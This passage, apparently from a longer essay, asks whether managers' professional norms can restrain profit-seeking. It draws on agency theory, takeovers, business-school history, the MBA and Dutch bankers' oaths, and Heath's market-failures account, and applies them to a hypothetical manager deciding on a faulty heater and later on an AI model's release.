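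Equal profits can have several causes. Competition may have left managers no choice, or they may have had a choice and wanted profit anyway, like the executives whom *Fortune*'s editors praised in 1951. Average profits also don't show whether a company held back one dangerous product. Mizruchi adds that companies face different obstacles, so their results don't directly reflect their managers' motives. The finding about dismissals is harder to reconcile with managerial discretion, because it concerns what managers stand to lose.

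Berle and Means counted directors as managers, together with the senior officers, so the group that had escaped shareholder control included the board. A board chosen by management might answer to nobody and still dismiss the chief executive, as Tarn's directors might fire Lund after a bad year. Directors who expect profits can therefore limit a chief executive's discretion without help from shareholders, and a norm that only chief executives shared would not protect them from their boards.

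### Takeover as a substitute for the vote

In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne described a way for scattered shareholders to discipline managers without voting, which he called the market for corporate control.

Suppose Tarn would be worth $40 million under a hard-working manager, or $40,000 a share. Lund takes long holidays and turns away profitable orders. Shareholders don't organize against him, but some sell, and the price falls to $30,000. A buyer sees the gap, offers $35,000 a share, and acquires 501 shares for about $17.5 million. With a majority of the votes, the buyer elects a new board, which replaces Lund. If the new manager brings the price back to $40,000, the buyer's shares are worth about $20 million, a gain of about $2.5 million before costs. Lund can foresee this, so he may work harder even if no one ever makes a bid.

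A takeover is profitable only if the gap covers the premium and the legal fees, and shareholders who expect the bid to succeed may refuse to sell for less than $40,000. Takeovers also threaten a standing policy more than a single decision, and a professional norm works like a standing policy. If Lund holds back the heater for one winter, the $4 million is gone by spring, and a buyer who dismisses him then cannot recover it. If he instead spends $400,000 every year on safety tests that no law requires, an investor who wants a 10% return will value the company at $4 million less, or $4,000 a share, and a buyer could capture this amount by stopping the tests.

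However, the buyer profits only by finding a manager who will stop the tests. If every competent person in Lund's job would insist on them, replacing Lund gains the buyer nothing, and Tarn's lower price reflects what it costs to make heaters safely. A norm shared by the whole occupation would therefore not expose a firm to takeover the way one manager's scruples do.

Manne wrote before the takeover wave of the 1980s, when 143 of the *Fortune* 500, or 28%, lost their independence, according to *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025). Many managers had much less freedom by 1989 than managers had in the 1950s.

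### Agency theory and the price of a scruple

Michael Jensen and William Meckling made what became the standard case for private discipline in 1976. In their agency theory, they treated managers as agents of the shareholders and asked how to align the interests of the two.

While Marlow owns all of Tarn, she bears the full cost of a grander office. After she sells 95% of the shares, she bears only 5% of that cost, so she will probably spend more on her office. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares, so Marlow bears the cost of the expected waste when she sells. This gives her a reason to accept audits, an independent board or limits on her spending, which raise the price she can get. Jensen and Meckling thought that such arrangements reduce the cost of separating ownership from control but never eliminate it. They thought that competition, lenders and the threat of takeover reduce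 it further, and they saw almost no role for the state.

Which remedy works depends on what managers do wrong. Ma and Shleifer read the field's history this way, matching each author's remedy to the failing he feared.

| Author | Failing feared most | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Berle and Means (1932) | Self-dealing | Law |
| Manne (1965) | Lack of effort | Takeovers |
| Jensen and Meckling (1976) | Perquisites, such as lavish offices | Share ownership, monitoring, the need to return to investors for money |
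| Jensen (1986) | Wasteful growth | Debt, dividends and takeovers |

If Lund owns 50 of Tarn's 1,000 shares, he bears 5 cents of every dollar the company loses. He will therefore not spend a dollar of company money on office furniture if doing so is worth only 3 cents to him. But a dollar that he moves into his own bank account is worth a full dollar to him, so a 5% stake will not stop him from taking it. Incentive pay can therefore curb perquisites, but preventing theft requires the law. Berle and Means put little trust in markets because they feared theft.

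The same calculation applies to the heater. Lund's 50 shares are worth $2 million, and a delay that costs Tarn $4 million costs him $200,000, a tenth of his wealth if the shares are all he owns. If he had no shares, he could follow his profession's norm without losing money. Because he has them, he delays only if his conscience and the respect of his peers are worth more to him than $200,000. Ma and Shleifer use an example with the same proportions to argue that a small percentage of a company can be a strong incentive, whereas Jensen had come to think such incentives were weak. Their example is a manager tempted by a wasteful project, but incentive pay also discourages managers from acting on their scruples when doing so would lower the value of their shares.

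Agency theory has no separate category for scruples. Jensen and Meckling's list of perquisites includes office furniture, "the kind and amount of charitable contributions" and the love and respect of employees. On this account, a manager who gives up profit because his peers would think the product unsafe is spending shareholders' money on his own satisfaction. Their model makes this true by definition, so it is not a finding about why managers hold back. The table also includes only failings towards shareholders, which leaves out a customer poisoned by the heater. The theory explains well how investors can get managers to serve them, but it gives no reason to think the public benefits when managers do so.

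By 1986 Jensen thought that managers of rich companies wasted spare cash on growth and acquisitions. He wanted companies to take on debt, which would force managers to pay out that cash because a company that misses its interest payments may go bankrupt. General Electric had the kind of surplus he wanted companies to give up, and that surplus had let Owen Young speak of a "fair rate of return". Debt removes the money a manager could spend on wasteful expansion, but also the money that could get the company through a winter without selling a faulty heater.

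### Self-dealing, comfort and the quarterly target

How managers use their discretion depends on the law. Large companies in much of the world have a controlling owner, and Becht and DeLong note in *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?* that parent companies have substantial control over listed firms in most countries other than the United States. Ma and Shleifer report that where the law protects outside investors poorly, controlling owners commonly move the company's wealth to themselves, for instance by selling assets to it at inflated prices. The Belgian billionaire Albert Frère described the outsider's position as "small minority shareholder, small fool; big minority shareholder, big fool". American securities law and fiduciary duties have made such self-dealing rarer. Berle therefore had reason to fear what managers would do without an enforceable duty, and a professional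 norm would need the support of legal rules against theft.

Where the law does prevent theft, managers may still put their own comfort ahead of profit. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), using laws that many American states passed in the 1980s to hinder hostile takeovers. These laws typically stopped a buyer from merging with the target for several years unless the target's board had agreed beforehand. Each law covered companies incorporated in that state, wherever their plants were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in the same state, facing the same local economy, when only one belonged to a newly protected company.

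In the protected companies, wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Managers trying to build empires would have opened more plants. These managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions and been more generous to the people around them, perhaps to prevent conflict. Dodd might have welcomed the gains for some workers, but nothing in the results suggests that managers applied a standard of public duty, and the study did not measure product safety or anything else a customer would notice.

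Later work has weakened the evidence from 2003. Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016) that the laws added little protection, because boards already had a stronger defence in the "poison pill", which lets shareholders other than a hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply, diluting the bidder's stake. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry re-examined nine studies that relied on such laws. The conclusions changed substantially when they accounted for court rulings, earlier statutes, companies' own defences and the firms that had lobbied for protection. It is still plausible that some protected managers want a quiet life.

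Other managers give up value to look profitable. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Of these, 78% said they would sacrifice economic value to keep earnings smooth. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. The survey did not observe actual decisions, but executives had little to gain from admitting to such conduct.

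Agency theory does not easily explain these answers, since the executives were harming the shareholders whose approval they sought. The executives also worried that missing the target would make them look incompetent. Meeting it had become something like an occupational norm, and a harmful one, like the norm that would lead Lund's peers to admire him for launching on time. The executives also preferred cutting real spending to adjusting the accounts, even when accounting rules allowed the adjustment. This was probably because auditors and regulators were watching the accounts closely after the scandals of the preceding years, while nobody was checking whether a company had skimped on maintenance.

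Incentive pay may have made this worse. Share-based pay hardly existed for American executives in the early 20th century, and by the 21st it made up most of their pay in the large companies that Ma and Shleifer describe. Jensen had proposed incentive pay as a remedy for managerial discretion, but by 2005 he was warning that managers of overvalued companies would manipulate earnings and make destructive acquisitions to keep the share price up.

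### Restraint under unions, the state and the banks

American managers do seem to have used their discretion with some public restraint in one period, after the Second World War. *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (Mizruchi, 2013) describes the heads of the largest companies at that time as moderate and pragmatic. Many worked through the Committee for Economic Development, a business group founded in 1942, which accepted that government should act against unemployment and was sometimes willing to support higher taxes. Most of these executives disliked unions but learned to bargain with them.

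Mizruchi attributes this to the executives' circumstances rather than their good character. Unions were strong enough to shut down a plant, and after the New Deal and the war executives knew that government could regulate them much more heavily if the public lost patience. The large commercial banks also had a moderating influence, because their boards brought together chief executives from many industries, who could work out a common view and restrain colleagues who strayed too far from it. Companies also needed investors less. According to figures cited in Mizruchi's earlier article, American corporations relied relatively little on outside finance in the 1950s and early 1960s, and increasingly from 1966.

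These conditions did not last. In the 1970s large companies organized against regulation and unions, with considerable success. Banks lost their central place as big borrowers found other sources of funding, and the takeovers of the 1980s then removed many executives from the old elite. In Mizruchi's account, their successors were good at lobbying for their own companies but much worse at acting together for any wider purpose.

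Executives under the same pressure could have fought every union contract, as many had before the war, so their restraint was not entirely a response to force. But the norms did not survive on their own. The unions and the state weakened in roughly the same years that the takeover threat grew, so we cannot tell from the history which change did more damage. The post-war elite also had an advantage that most managers lack, because its members met regularly and knew when one of them had broken the norms, although they could not stop him from running a company.

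## Could management become a profession?

Chief executives in the post-war years could only think less of a colleague who broke their rules, whereas doctors can take away a colleague's right to practise. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, Khurana, Nohria and Penrice of Harvard Business School proposed giving managers a similar power over one another in *Management as a Profession* (2004). They considered new laws an expensive way to get responsible conduct and calls for personal integrity "ultimately toothless", and hoped a profession would do better than either. The second premise, that professional norms can guide how managers use their discretion, depends on whether managers could form a profession.

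### Four criteria

Khurana and colleagues chose four criteria from the sociology of the professions. Members of a profession share a body of knowledge that rests on widely accepted theory, and they must prove they have it before they may practise. They commit to using this knowledge for the public good and give up maximizing profit, though they may still make one. In return, society lets them govern themselves and keep outsiders from doing their work. They also have a code of ethics, with ways of monitoring members and punishing those who break it.

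By this account, medicine and law meet all four criteria, and management falls short on each. Khurana and colleagues did not score engineering, which is somewhere in between. Engineers share a large body of tested theory, and their codes put public safety first, but many American states let manufacturers employ engineers who have no licence. An engineer who signs the plans for a bridge can lose the right to sign others, but the engineer who designed Tarn's sensor probably never had a licence.

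| Criterion | Medicine | Law | Engineering | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge resting on accepted theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Proof of knowledge before practice | Yes | Yes | For some work | No |
| Public good ahead of maximum profit | In principle | In principle | In its codes | No |
| Code with monitoring and sanctions | Yes | Yes | Mainly for licence holders | No |

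Management falls furthest short of the established professions on certification. A doctor must earn a medical degree, pass a licensing examination and complete some continuing education to keep the licence. Managers face no similar requirements, even when their work is technical. Khurana and colleagues point out that senior managers may sit on boards that have to approve risky financial derivatives, yet they are not required to know anything about derivatives.

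An essay on Common Dreams (2009) illustrates the commitment to the public good with an eye surgeon who examined a patient, told her she needed no operation and sent her back to her general practitioner. Few people expect a car dealer to tell them they don't need a new car. Some surgeons operate only for the fee, but their patients can file a complaint.

### From training to exclusion

A surgeon first learns her profession's code at medical school, where her teachers explain what it means and what happens to people who break it. Examiners test her on it before she gets a licence, and she must follow it to keep the licence. If she operates on a healthy eye, the patient can complain to a governing body made up of respected members of the profession. Unlike the patient, they know what a competent surgeon would have seen in that eye. They can reprimand her or revoke her licence, and without a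 licence no hospital can lawfully employ her as a surgeon.

Suppose that Lund ships the heater. He may never have studied management, and nobody examined him on it. An injured customer can sue Tarn, and the state can regulate sensors, but no professional body will hear a complaint that Lund fell below the standards of a manager. If the board dismisses him, a competitor can hire him the next day. Some managers do get training, but no professional body can discipline them or bar them from management.

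Better training alone would not fill the gap. *Managers Have No Professional Ethics* (Salmon, 2007) published in full an email in which Khurana observed that business-ethics courses encourage students to reflect on their own values and then choose a way of making decisions that fits them. He argued that professional ethics work through institutions and concern what practitioners owe society and one another. An ethics course might strengthen Lund's conscience, but it gives his successor no reason to show restraint.

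The threat of exclusion would also influence Lund's successor. With Lund's 50 shares, he would lose the same $200,000 by delaying the heater. Suppose he expects to earn another $5 million before he retires, all of it from work that requires a licence. A 4% chance of losing the licence for shipping the heater would then cost him as much, on average, as the delay. If the chance were much higher, he too would probably refuse to ship it.

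An occupation can take every step towards becoming a profession and still fail to constrain its members. Khurana and colleagues concede that lawyers and accountants, who have their own licences and codes, helped the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Enron also had a code of ethics.

### How the business schools gave up the aim

Americans had tried to make management a profession before. Khurana told the story in *From Higher Aims to Hired Hands* (2007), a history of American business schools. The first was Wharton, founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1881. According to Butler's review of the book, *The invention of the business school*, salaried managers were trying to establish that they, rather than shareholders or workers, should control large companies. Scandals had also made the public distrust big business. A university degree and an ethic of service promised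 to make managers respectable, and in 1916 the schools formed an association to turn management into "a genuine profession".

Practitioners led the push to make medicine and law professions, because they wanted to distinguish themselves from quacks and hacks. The push to make management a profession came mostly from academics, along with a few managers who wanted higher status. They all believed, Khurana told Inside Higher Ed, that "if we build the business school, the profession will come." But they never settled whom business was responsible to, the question that later divided Berle and Dodd.

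They also did not settle what managers needed to know. Khurana and colleagues describe early schools that collected courses from elsewhere in the university, such as accounting and business law, and others that taught one industry at a time, such as banking or lumber. By the 1930s, schools were increasingly dividing their teaching into finance, operations, marketing and administration. This division suited the jobs employers had to fill, but it did not come from a theory of management. Researchers looked for such a theory in sociology, psychology and physiology, which Harvard studied in a "Fatigue Laboratory", before returning to economics.

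After the Second World War, outside money sped up that turn. The Ford Foundation gave Harvard Business School alone $5.2 million between 1953 and 1964, and business schools hired economists, statisticians and mathematicians to make their teaching more scientific. In the 1970s, some business-school economists developed agency theory, under which managers had no duty to the public. The share of Harvard's business graduates who went into fields such as finance and consulting also rose, from 23% in 1965 to 52% in 1985.

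Carr notes in *Getting Down to Business* that in 1990 the Business Roundtable, a group of big-company chief executives, still said managers should balance the interests of shareholders, customers, suppliers and communities. By 1997 its members held that management's duty was to stockholders. Khurana regrets the change, but Carr thinks he shares some of the founders' naivety. Carr's favourite quotation in Khurana's book is that a school of business "means a school where you learn to make money", which the critic John Jay Chapman told a dinner for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1924.

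The schools probably had less to give up than Khurana's title implies. They could award degrees and teach ideals, but they never controlled who could run a company. Takeovers and institutional investors were also changing managers' incentives around the time agency theory changed what the schools taught. So even if a school had kept its higher aims, its graduates might have abandoned them at work.

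### The MBA Oath

In 2009, after the financial crisis, two Harvard students, Max Anderson and Peter Escher, tried again, working with classmates to write an oath for MBA graduates. Signers declared that their purpose as managers was "to serve the greater good", according to the original wording reproduced in City AM's *Harvard Business School Students the MBA Oath*. They promised to act with integrity and to safeguard the interests of shareholders, co-workers, customers and society. More than 400 Harvard students signed that June, according to *Going Beyond MBA Oaths*, a Harvard Business Review article by Ben Heineman, formerly General Electric's senior vice president for law and public affairs.

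The founders of the MBA Oath hoped for hundreds of thousands of signatures. Ten years later, ACC Docket's *An Assessment of the MBA Oath After 10 Years* put the total at 9,290, including 118 from the class of 2018. The wording had also become milder. Signers now described their purpose as "to lead people and manage resources to create value", without mentioning the greater good, and no longer promised to safeguard each group's interests.

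They did promise to refrain from "business practices harmful to society". But even CSR NEWS's *Management Ethics & Oaths Without Professionalization*, which defends the oath, called this phrase too broad to give practically any guidance. Lund could sign the oath and ship the heater, telling himself that warm homes would do more good than the sensor would do harm. The oath also made signers "accountable to my peers", but no body of peers existed to hear the case.

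Signing the MBA Oath gave graduates no privilege that they could later lose. In *Why The MBA Oath Is Total Bunk*, Barry (2012), then a Harvard business student, pointed out that doctors' oaths belong to a larger system in which society gives trained people special powers, such as prescribing dangerous drugs. Nobody needs an MBA to run a large company, and Barry thought nobody should, because guilds hinder innovation and make the public pay for their protection. Khurana and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by observing that medical progress accelerated after doctors became a profession, though this doesn't show that licensing caused it.

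Heineman praised the students but warned that oaths and codes are empty unless something backs them. He cited Siemens, which had a strongly worded code against bribery but had just paid more than $1.5 billion in fines and penalties over a bribery scandal.

### Is there anything to certify?

The Cambridge professor Richard Barker argued in 2010 that management could never become a profession. CBS News' *Maybe Management isn't a Profession After All* quotes him as saying that a professional is an expert, while a manager is "a jack-of-all-trades and master of none". People without MBAs run companies perfectly well, but nobody wants a nurse to perform brain surgery. According to LeClair's *Can business schools be professional schools if management is not a profession?* (2010), Barker thought that business education develops a "skill of integration", which is hard to test. To decide about the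 heater, Lund has to combine an engineer's results with a sales forecast and a guess about how patient the bank will be. An examiner could ask him about each of these separately, but would learn little about how well he combines them.

Khurana and colleagues already considered a version of this objection. Many doctors and lawyers also say they learned their work on hospital rotations or by negotiating settlements, not in a classroom. A profession can therefore teach and test explicit knowledge while leaving the rest to experience. This is a good answer to the claim that reliance on judgment rules out a profession, but it does not show that management has enough explicit knowledge to test. Khurana and colleagues say that management's basic principles are still "by no means evident".

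LeClair thinks Barker overlooked the purpose beyond self-interest that makes a school professional. But he accepts that business schools will never decide who can become a manager, so his reply defends professional education more than the idea that management could be a profession.

Roger Martin, the dean of a Canadian business school, had a different reason for doubt. He observed that an occupation tends to become a regulated profession when one identifiable practitioner can do serious harm, whereas people usually blame a team for bad management. He admits that chief executives do get singled out for blame, so his point is weaker for them. "Management" covers everyone from a shop supervisor to Lund, and Khurana and colleagues worry about generalizing across such a mixed group. A profession limited to the people who can approve the sale of a dangerous product would be much easier to define.

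Heineman challenged the comparison by denying that law is the kind of profession Khurana had in mind. In Harvard Business Review's *Management as a Profession* (2010), a reply with the same main title, he wrote that law has no common body of knowledge, that good law schools teach ways of thinking, and that students cram the rules for the bar exam and promptly forget them. He found it "quaint" to read that lawyers renounce maximum profit, when their firms compete over profits per partner. Bar associations do enforce codes, but mostly against conduct that is often illegal anyway, such as stealing from clients or lying in court. The codes give lawyers little help with the harder question of whether something lawful is also right.

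Lund's heater raises that question because selling it would be lawful. If Heineman is correct, even a profession with licences and disciplinary hearings might not address the sale.

Khurana had accepted much of this description by the time he discussed the erosion of law and medicine in The Practice's *The Changing Nature of Professionalism* (2015). He suggested that a profession is more likely to lose its character under stronger market forces, as when people start to treat patients as consumers. On this view, the decline of law firms shows what happens when a profession loses its protection from the market, and it doesn't discredit the professional ideal. But the decline makes his proposal look less promising, because managers would have to start a profession while competing in the market, without the monopoly and generations of tradition that protected lawyers.

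Copying doctors and lawyers poses another problem. They put the interests of a patient or client ahead of their own, but Lund has no single client. His decisions affect customers, workers, shareholders and the people who live near the factory, so a rule to put the client first would not tell him whose interests to put first. A rule to serve all of them would give him the unlimited discretion that Berle feared. Khurana and colleagues point out that lawyers also provide a public good, the rule of law, by serving private clients, but they do not identify an equivalent good for managers.

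### Heath's market failures account

The philosopher Joseph Heath has proposed that managers' professional norms should serve an efficient market. Rauterberg (2016) places Heath's account between shareholder primacy and the view that managers should balance everyone's interests. Heath accepts much of shareholder primacy but adds limits based on the reasons for having markets.

von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, sets out the reasoning. The best argument for letting companies pursue profit is that competition tends to use resources efficiently. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that under ideal conditions a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Real markets fail in known ways. Sellers may know more than buyers, a firm may have enough power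 to set prices, or a sale may impose costs on outsiders, as pollution does. Profit from such a failure does not have the justification that profit normally has. Governments correct some failures by regulation, but the law is blunt and often late. Managers should therefore behave, very roughly, as if the rules that ought to exist already did.

This gives Lund a fairly definite answer. Selling a heater with a hidden fault would exploit customers' ignorance and harm them without compensation, so he must not sell it as it is. But he may take every kettle customer from a competitor by making better kettles. The duty is much more precise than a promise to serve the greater good. It still needs some refinement, since patents deliberately create temporary monopolies to reward invention, and a new firm may profit from high prices by undercutting them.

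Suppose Lund leaves Tarn to run an AI developer with a new model ready to release. The model would earn $500 million in a year and give customers benefits worth $300 million more than they pay. But criminals might use it to shut down hospitals' computers. Lund's staff estimate a 1 in 100 chance of this happening and $100 billion in damage if it does, nearly all of it to people who never bought the model and could not recover their losses from the company.

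Immediate release would cost outsiders an expected $1 billion and bring $800 million in benefits, leaving society $200 million worse off. Building a filter would take three months and cut the risk tenfold, reducing the expected cost to $100 million. The delay would lose a quarter of the year's benefits, leaving $600 million and a net gain of $500 million. The company would still earn $125 million more by releasing at once, but only because it would not pay outsiders for the risk they bear. On Heath's account, Lund must wait. Adding up dollars is a simplification, since strict Pareto efficiency also depends on whether anyone compensates the people who remain at risk.

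Von Kriegstein accepts the content of this duty but doubts that it comes from a manager's profession. He thinks the firm defines a manager's role more than the market does, and that a manager is primarily the owners' agent. He therefore applies the duty to shareholders. An agent may do for them only what they could permissibly do themselves, so Marlow cannot escape the duty by hiring Lund to sell the heater. Tawney thought that a manager who cheapened the product to raise the dividend was doing his duty, but von Kriegstein does not accept loyalty to the owners as an excuse. Von Kriegstein's version is easier to reconcile with company law's idea of loyalty, but it gives managers no occupational standard of their own.

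A more serious objection for AI is that Heath derives the duty from a market that doesn't exist (Steinberg 2017, *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*). Economists call a related difficulty the problem of the second best, in which satisfying one condition for efficiency can make matters worse when another is missing. If a competitor will release a similar model next month without a filter, criminals can use that one. Lund's delay would then sacrifice $200 million in benefits while protecting hardly anyone, and it might send customers to a less careful company.

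This objection has merit, but it is also convenient, because a manager can nearly always point to someone less careful. It would be much weaker if the competitor's managers followed the same rule and Lund had good reason to expect them to. Heath's account describes the rule managers should follow, but only something like a profession could give Lund good reason to expect that the competitor's managers will follow it.

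### What AI managers would need to know

Lund's duty to wait also depends on the estimate of 1 in 100. Another competent manager might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. At that risk, releasing the model immediately brings a net gain of $700 million and waiting brings $590 million, so that manager should release it now. Waiting becomes the better choice when the risk is above about 1 in 450. Both managers have applied Heath's principle correctly, and a panel of their peers could discipline one of them only by showing that the manager's estimate was incompetent.

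Experts disagree at least this widely about the most serious risks of AI. Medicine can tolerate disagreement because doctors share a large core of accepted findings, even though later research may overturn some of them. There are no past cases from which to build such a core for a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened. An exam for AI managers that required one estimate of the danger would mostly test whether candidates agreed with the examiners.

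A profession could start with narrower knowledge. People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on how to test whether a filter works, or how to protect a model from thieves. They may also agree that a manager must not hide a bad result from the board. Similarly, auditors don't have to agree on what a company is worth to insist that it report its debts. Peers could discipline Lund for skipping a test without settling how dangerous the model was. But he could complete every test and still release something disastrous, especially if the tests became a box-ticking exercise, as Heineman says continuing education often is for lawyers.

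Companies would have to share even this narrower knowledge. A panel cannot judge whether Lund ignored a warning sign if only his company knows what the sign looks like. But AI developers have been competitors from the start, and they have commercial reasons to keep some of what they learn secret. In the 2015 conversation, Khurana said that professional education had drawn its strength from schools that worked together on standards, and he worried that they now saw one another as competitors.

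People who are not managers also hold much of the knowledge. The researchers who test a model may understand its faults far better than the chief executive who approves its release. A researcher who finds a fault is in much the same position as the engineer who designed Tarn's sensor. Neither has a professional licence to lose, and their employers may want to ship the product anyway.

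## Do professional norms hold when the employer wants something else?

No profession of managers exists to test, so researchers have studied people in related positions, including chief executives with business degrees, bankers who have sworn an oath, and doctors and nurses whose workplaces changed owners. In some of these studies the employer gained when people followed the norm, and in others it would have gained if they had broken it.

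### What a business degree changes

If business schools give managers norms, companies run by their graduates should behave differently. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) tests this with records of chief executives at about 9,900 listed American companies and with Danish registers that cover nearly every private firm. It follows companies where a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without, and compares them with companies whose chief executives still had no such degree.

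Five years after the change, workers earned 6% less than the comparison group in the United States and 3% less in Denmark. Labour's share of company income fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. Pay at these companies could still rise, but more slowly. Sales, investment and productivity did not improve. Profits rose by about 1.5% of assets, and much of the gain went to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

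A board might choose a business graduate as CEO because it already plans to hold down pay, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the previous CEO had retired, and found similar results. They also used the fact that boards with more business graduates among their outside directors tend to appoint a business graduate as CEO. Pay at those companies had followed the same path as elsewhere before the old CEO left. This doesn't fully rule out that such directors wanted lower pay all along and were waiting for a CEO who would deliver it.

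The clearest evidence comes from Danish exporters whose foreign customers suddenly wanted more of their products. If this happened to Tarn and the value each worker adds rose by 10%, wages would typically rise by 1.7% under a chief executive without a business degree, or $850 for someone on $50,000, but would not rise at all under a business graduate. When foreign demand fell, neither kind of manager cut wages.

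It is harder to say whether the schools caused this or attracted people who already thought that way. Danish managers with degrees in economics or engineering had no similar effect. Those who took business degrees after 1980, when the schools put more weight on shareholder value, lowered earnings by 3.6%, compared with 1.1% for earlier graduates. In a previous version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) used the influence of role models on students' choice of degree to argue that the schooling was responsible. The 2025 version leaves this to a companion paper, so it is best to treat the question as open.

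Either way, what managers believe about their job seems to affect how they use their discretion, which supports the second premise of the argument for professional norms. But shareholders had good reason to like this particular belief. Share prices rose after the appointments, and business graduates earned 2.5% more than other American chief executives in comparable positions. A norm that pays both the owners and the manager needs no enforcement, so its success is little evidence that a norm would hold if it cost them money.

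### Thinking as a banker

An occupation's existing norms may also be bad. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank for an online survey. About half, chosen at random, answered questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The others answered questions on topics such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, which nobody could check. Each winning toss paid about $20, and the bankers knew beforehand which side would win.

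This design cannot identify individual liars, but honest people should report a win about half the time. The bankers who had answered questions about television reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, which could easily be chance. Those who had just thought about their jobs reported 58.2%. If the excess over half came from lying, they reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. Thinking about work made no significant difference among 133 people from other industries, nor did thinking about banks among 222 students. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the norms of banking had weakened the norm of honesty, and suggested a professional oath as one remedy.

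The main result comes from one bank and a fairly small sample. The researchers warned, in a summary for the University of Zurich, against extending it to banking in general. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the task with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Thinking about work did not significantly increase the number of reported wins in either group. In the Asia-Pacific sample, both halves reported more wins than a fair coin should give, so some bankers probably lied whether or not they had their jobs in mind.

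Rahwan and colleagues offered at most $140, compared with $200 in the original study, and worked with commercial banks, whereas they describe the original study's bank as an investment bank. The reminder may also have failed in the Middle East. To check that bankers were thinking about work, the researchers asked them to complete words such as "_ _ o c k". Of the 71 who had answered questions about their jobs, only two wrote "stock", while 47 wrote "clock".

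A bigger problem is that the banks chose whether to take part. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Many of the others worried about what the study would find. Rahwan and colleagues therefore suspect that they tested only banks with a sound culture. Their results undermine the claim that bankers everywhere share a dishonest norm, but some banks may still have one, and those banks can refuse to be studied.

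### Nearly half of sworn advisers pushed the loan

The Netherlands adopted a banker's oath for the whole industry in 2015. Every bank employee must swear to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, with the customer's interests central. It is a stronger promise than the MBA Oath because it is compulsory, puts one group first and has a disciplinary body behind it. Loonen and Rutgers, in *Swearing to be a good banker*, point out that the government had no empirical study suggesting it would work.

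In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained auditors to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each auditor posed as a customer with €12,000 in savings who wanted a loan to buy an €8,000 car. According to a calculator from an independent Dutch budgeting institute, such a customer should keep €3,800 in reserve, which leaves enough to pay for the car. A loan would cost the customer interest and earn money for the bank. Dutch law had banned commissions for advisers, but selling a loan could still help them meet targets or win promotion.

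Of the advisers who heard only this story, 46.3% favoured the loan over the savings. When the auditor first mentioned the banker's oath and asked what it was for, 29.9% did. When the auditor instead asked more generally how the bank protected its customers, 35.8% did, but the difference from 46.3% was small enough to be due to chance.

All of these advisers had sworn the oath, yet nearly half pushed a product the customer did not need. They might have done worse without it, but Weitzel and Kirchler had no unsworn advisers for comparison because the whole industry had sworn. Their experiment instead tested the effect of reminding advisers of the oath. The reminder may have revived the adviser's sense of duty, or the adviser may have concluded that this customer knew where to complain. With the reminder, neutral advice rose from 4.5% of visits to 17.9%, but the average balance between recommending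 the loan and recommending the savings hardly changed. Many advisers apparently stopped pushing the loan but did not tell the customer to use the savings. An earlier test of an ethics course at a Dutch bank, which used a similar story, found no effect on advice.

Laboratory evidence is slightly more favorable to oaths. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) invited volunteers to sign a promise of honesty before a game in which they could earn more by lying. Signing cut lies by about half when the instructions called them lies, and had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. However, the experiment did not test whether an oath holds when an employer wants the signer to lie.

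### Which breaches reach the disciplinary committee

Anyone can report a bank employee to an independent foundation for breaking the oath. The foundation's managing director investigates and may bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee, which can reprimand employees, fine them or ban them from working in banking. Other banks can check the register of sanctions before they hire. NL Times' *Gambling, ethics issues prompt three dismissals over Banker's Oath violations* (2017) describes one of the first cases, in which an employee befriended an 85-year-old customer with mild dementia, took €4,750 from her account and gambled it away in a casino. He received an 18-month ban.

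In *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (2024), Herregodts, Winter and colleagues reviewed the system's first nine years. The foundation had received 1,296 reports and the committee had issued 214 rulings, 76 of them from a single affair in which employees had copied customers' signatures. In the 141 other rulings that the evaluators analysed, the committee upheld 93% of complaints and imposed 101 bans of two weeks to three years. In 42 of the 141 rulings, the employee was accused of looking through customers' accounts without a business reason.

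So exclusion is a real threat, at least to those who come before the committee, but the banks largely decide who does. Customers and other outsiders filed 905 reports and banks only 391, yet 95% of the reports that led to a complaint came from banks. The banks have no common policy on what to report, and one large bank had reported 215 cases while another had reported only five. In 114 of the 141 rulings, the employee had already left the bank concerned, so the ban mainly stopped a competitor from hiring someone the first employer no longer wanted.

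The committee's chair told the evaluators that the committee was meant to judge whether bankers put the client's interest or the bank's first, but that it almost never receives such cases. This is to be expected when employers make most of the useful reports, because an employee who steals or snoops harms the bank as well as the customer, while an adviser who sells an unnecessary loan helps the bank. Similarly, Tarn would report an engineer who stole sensors, but not Peter Lund for shipping a heater that the board wanted to sell.

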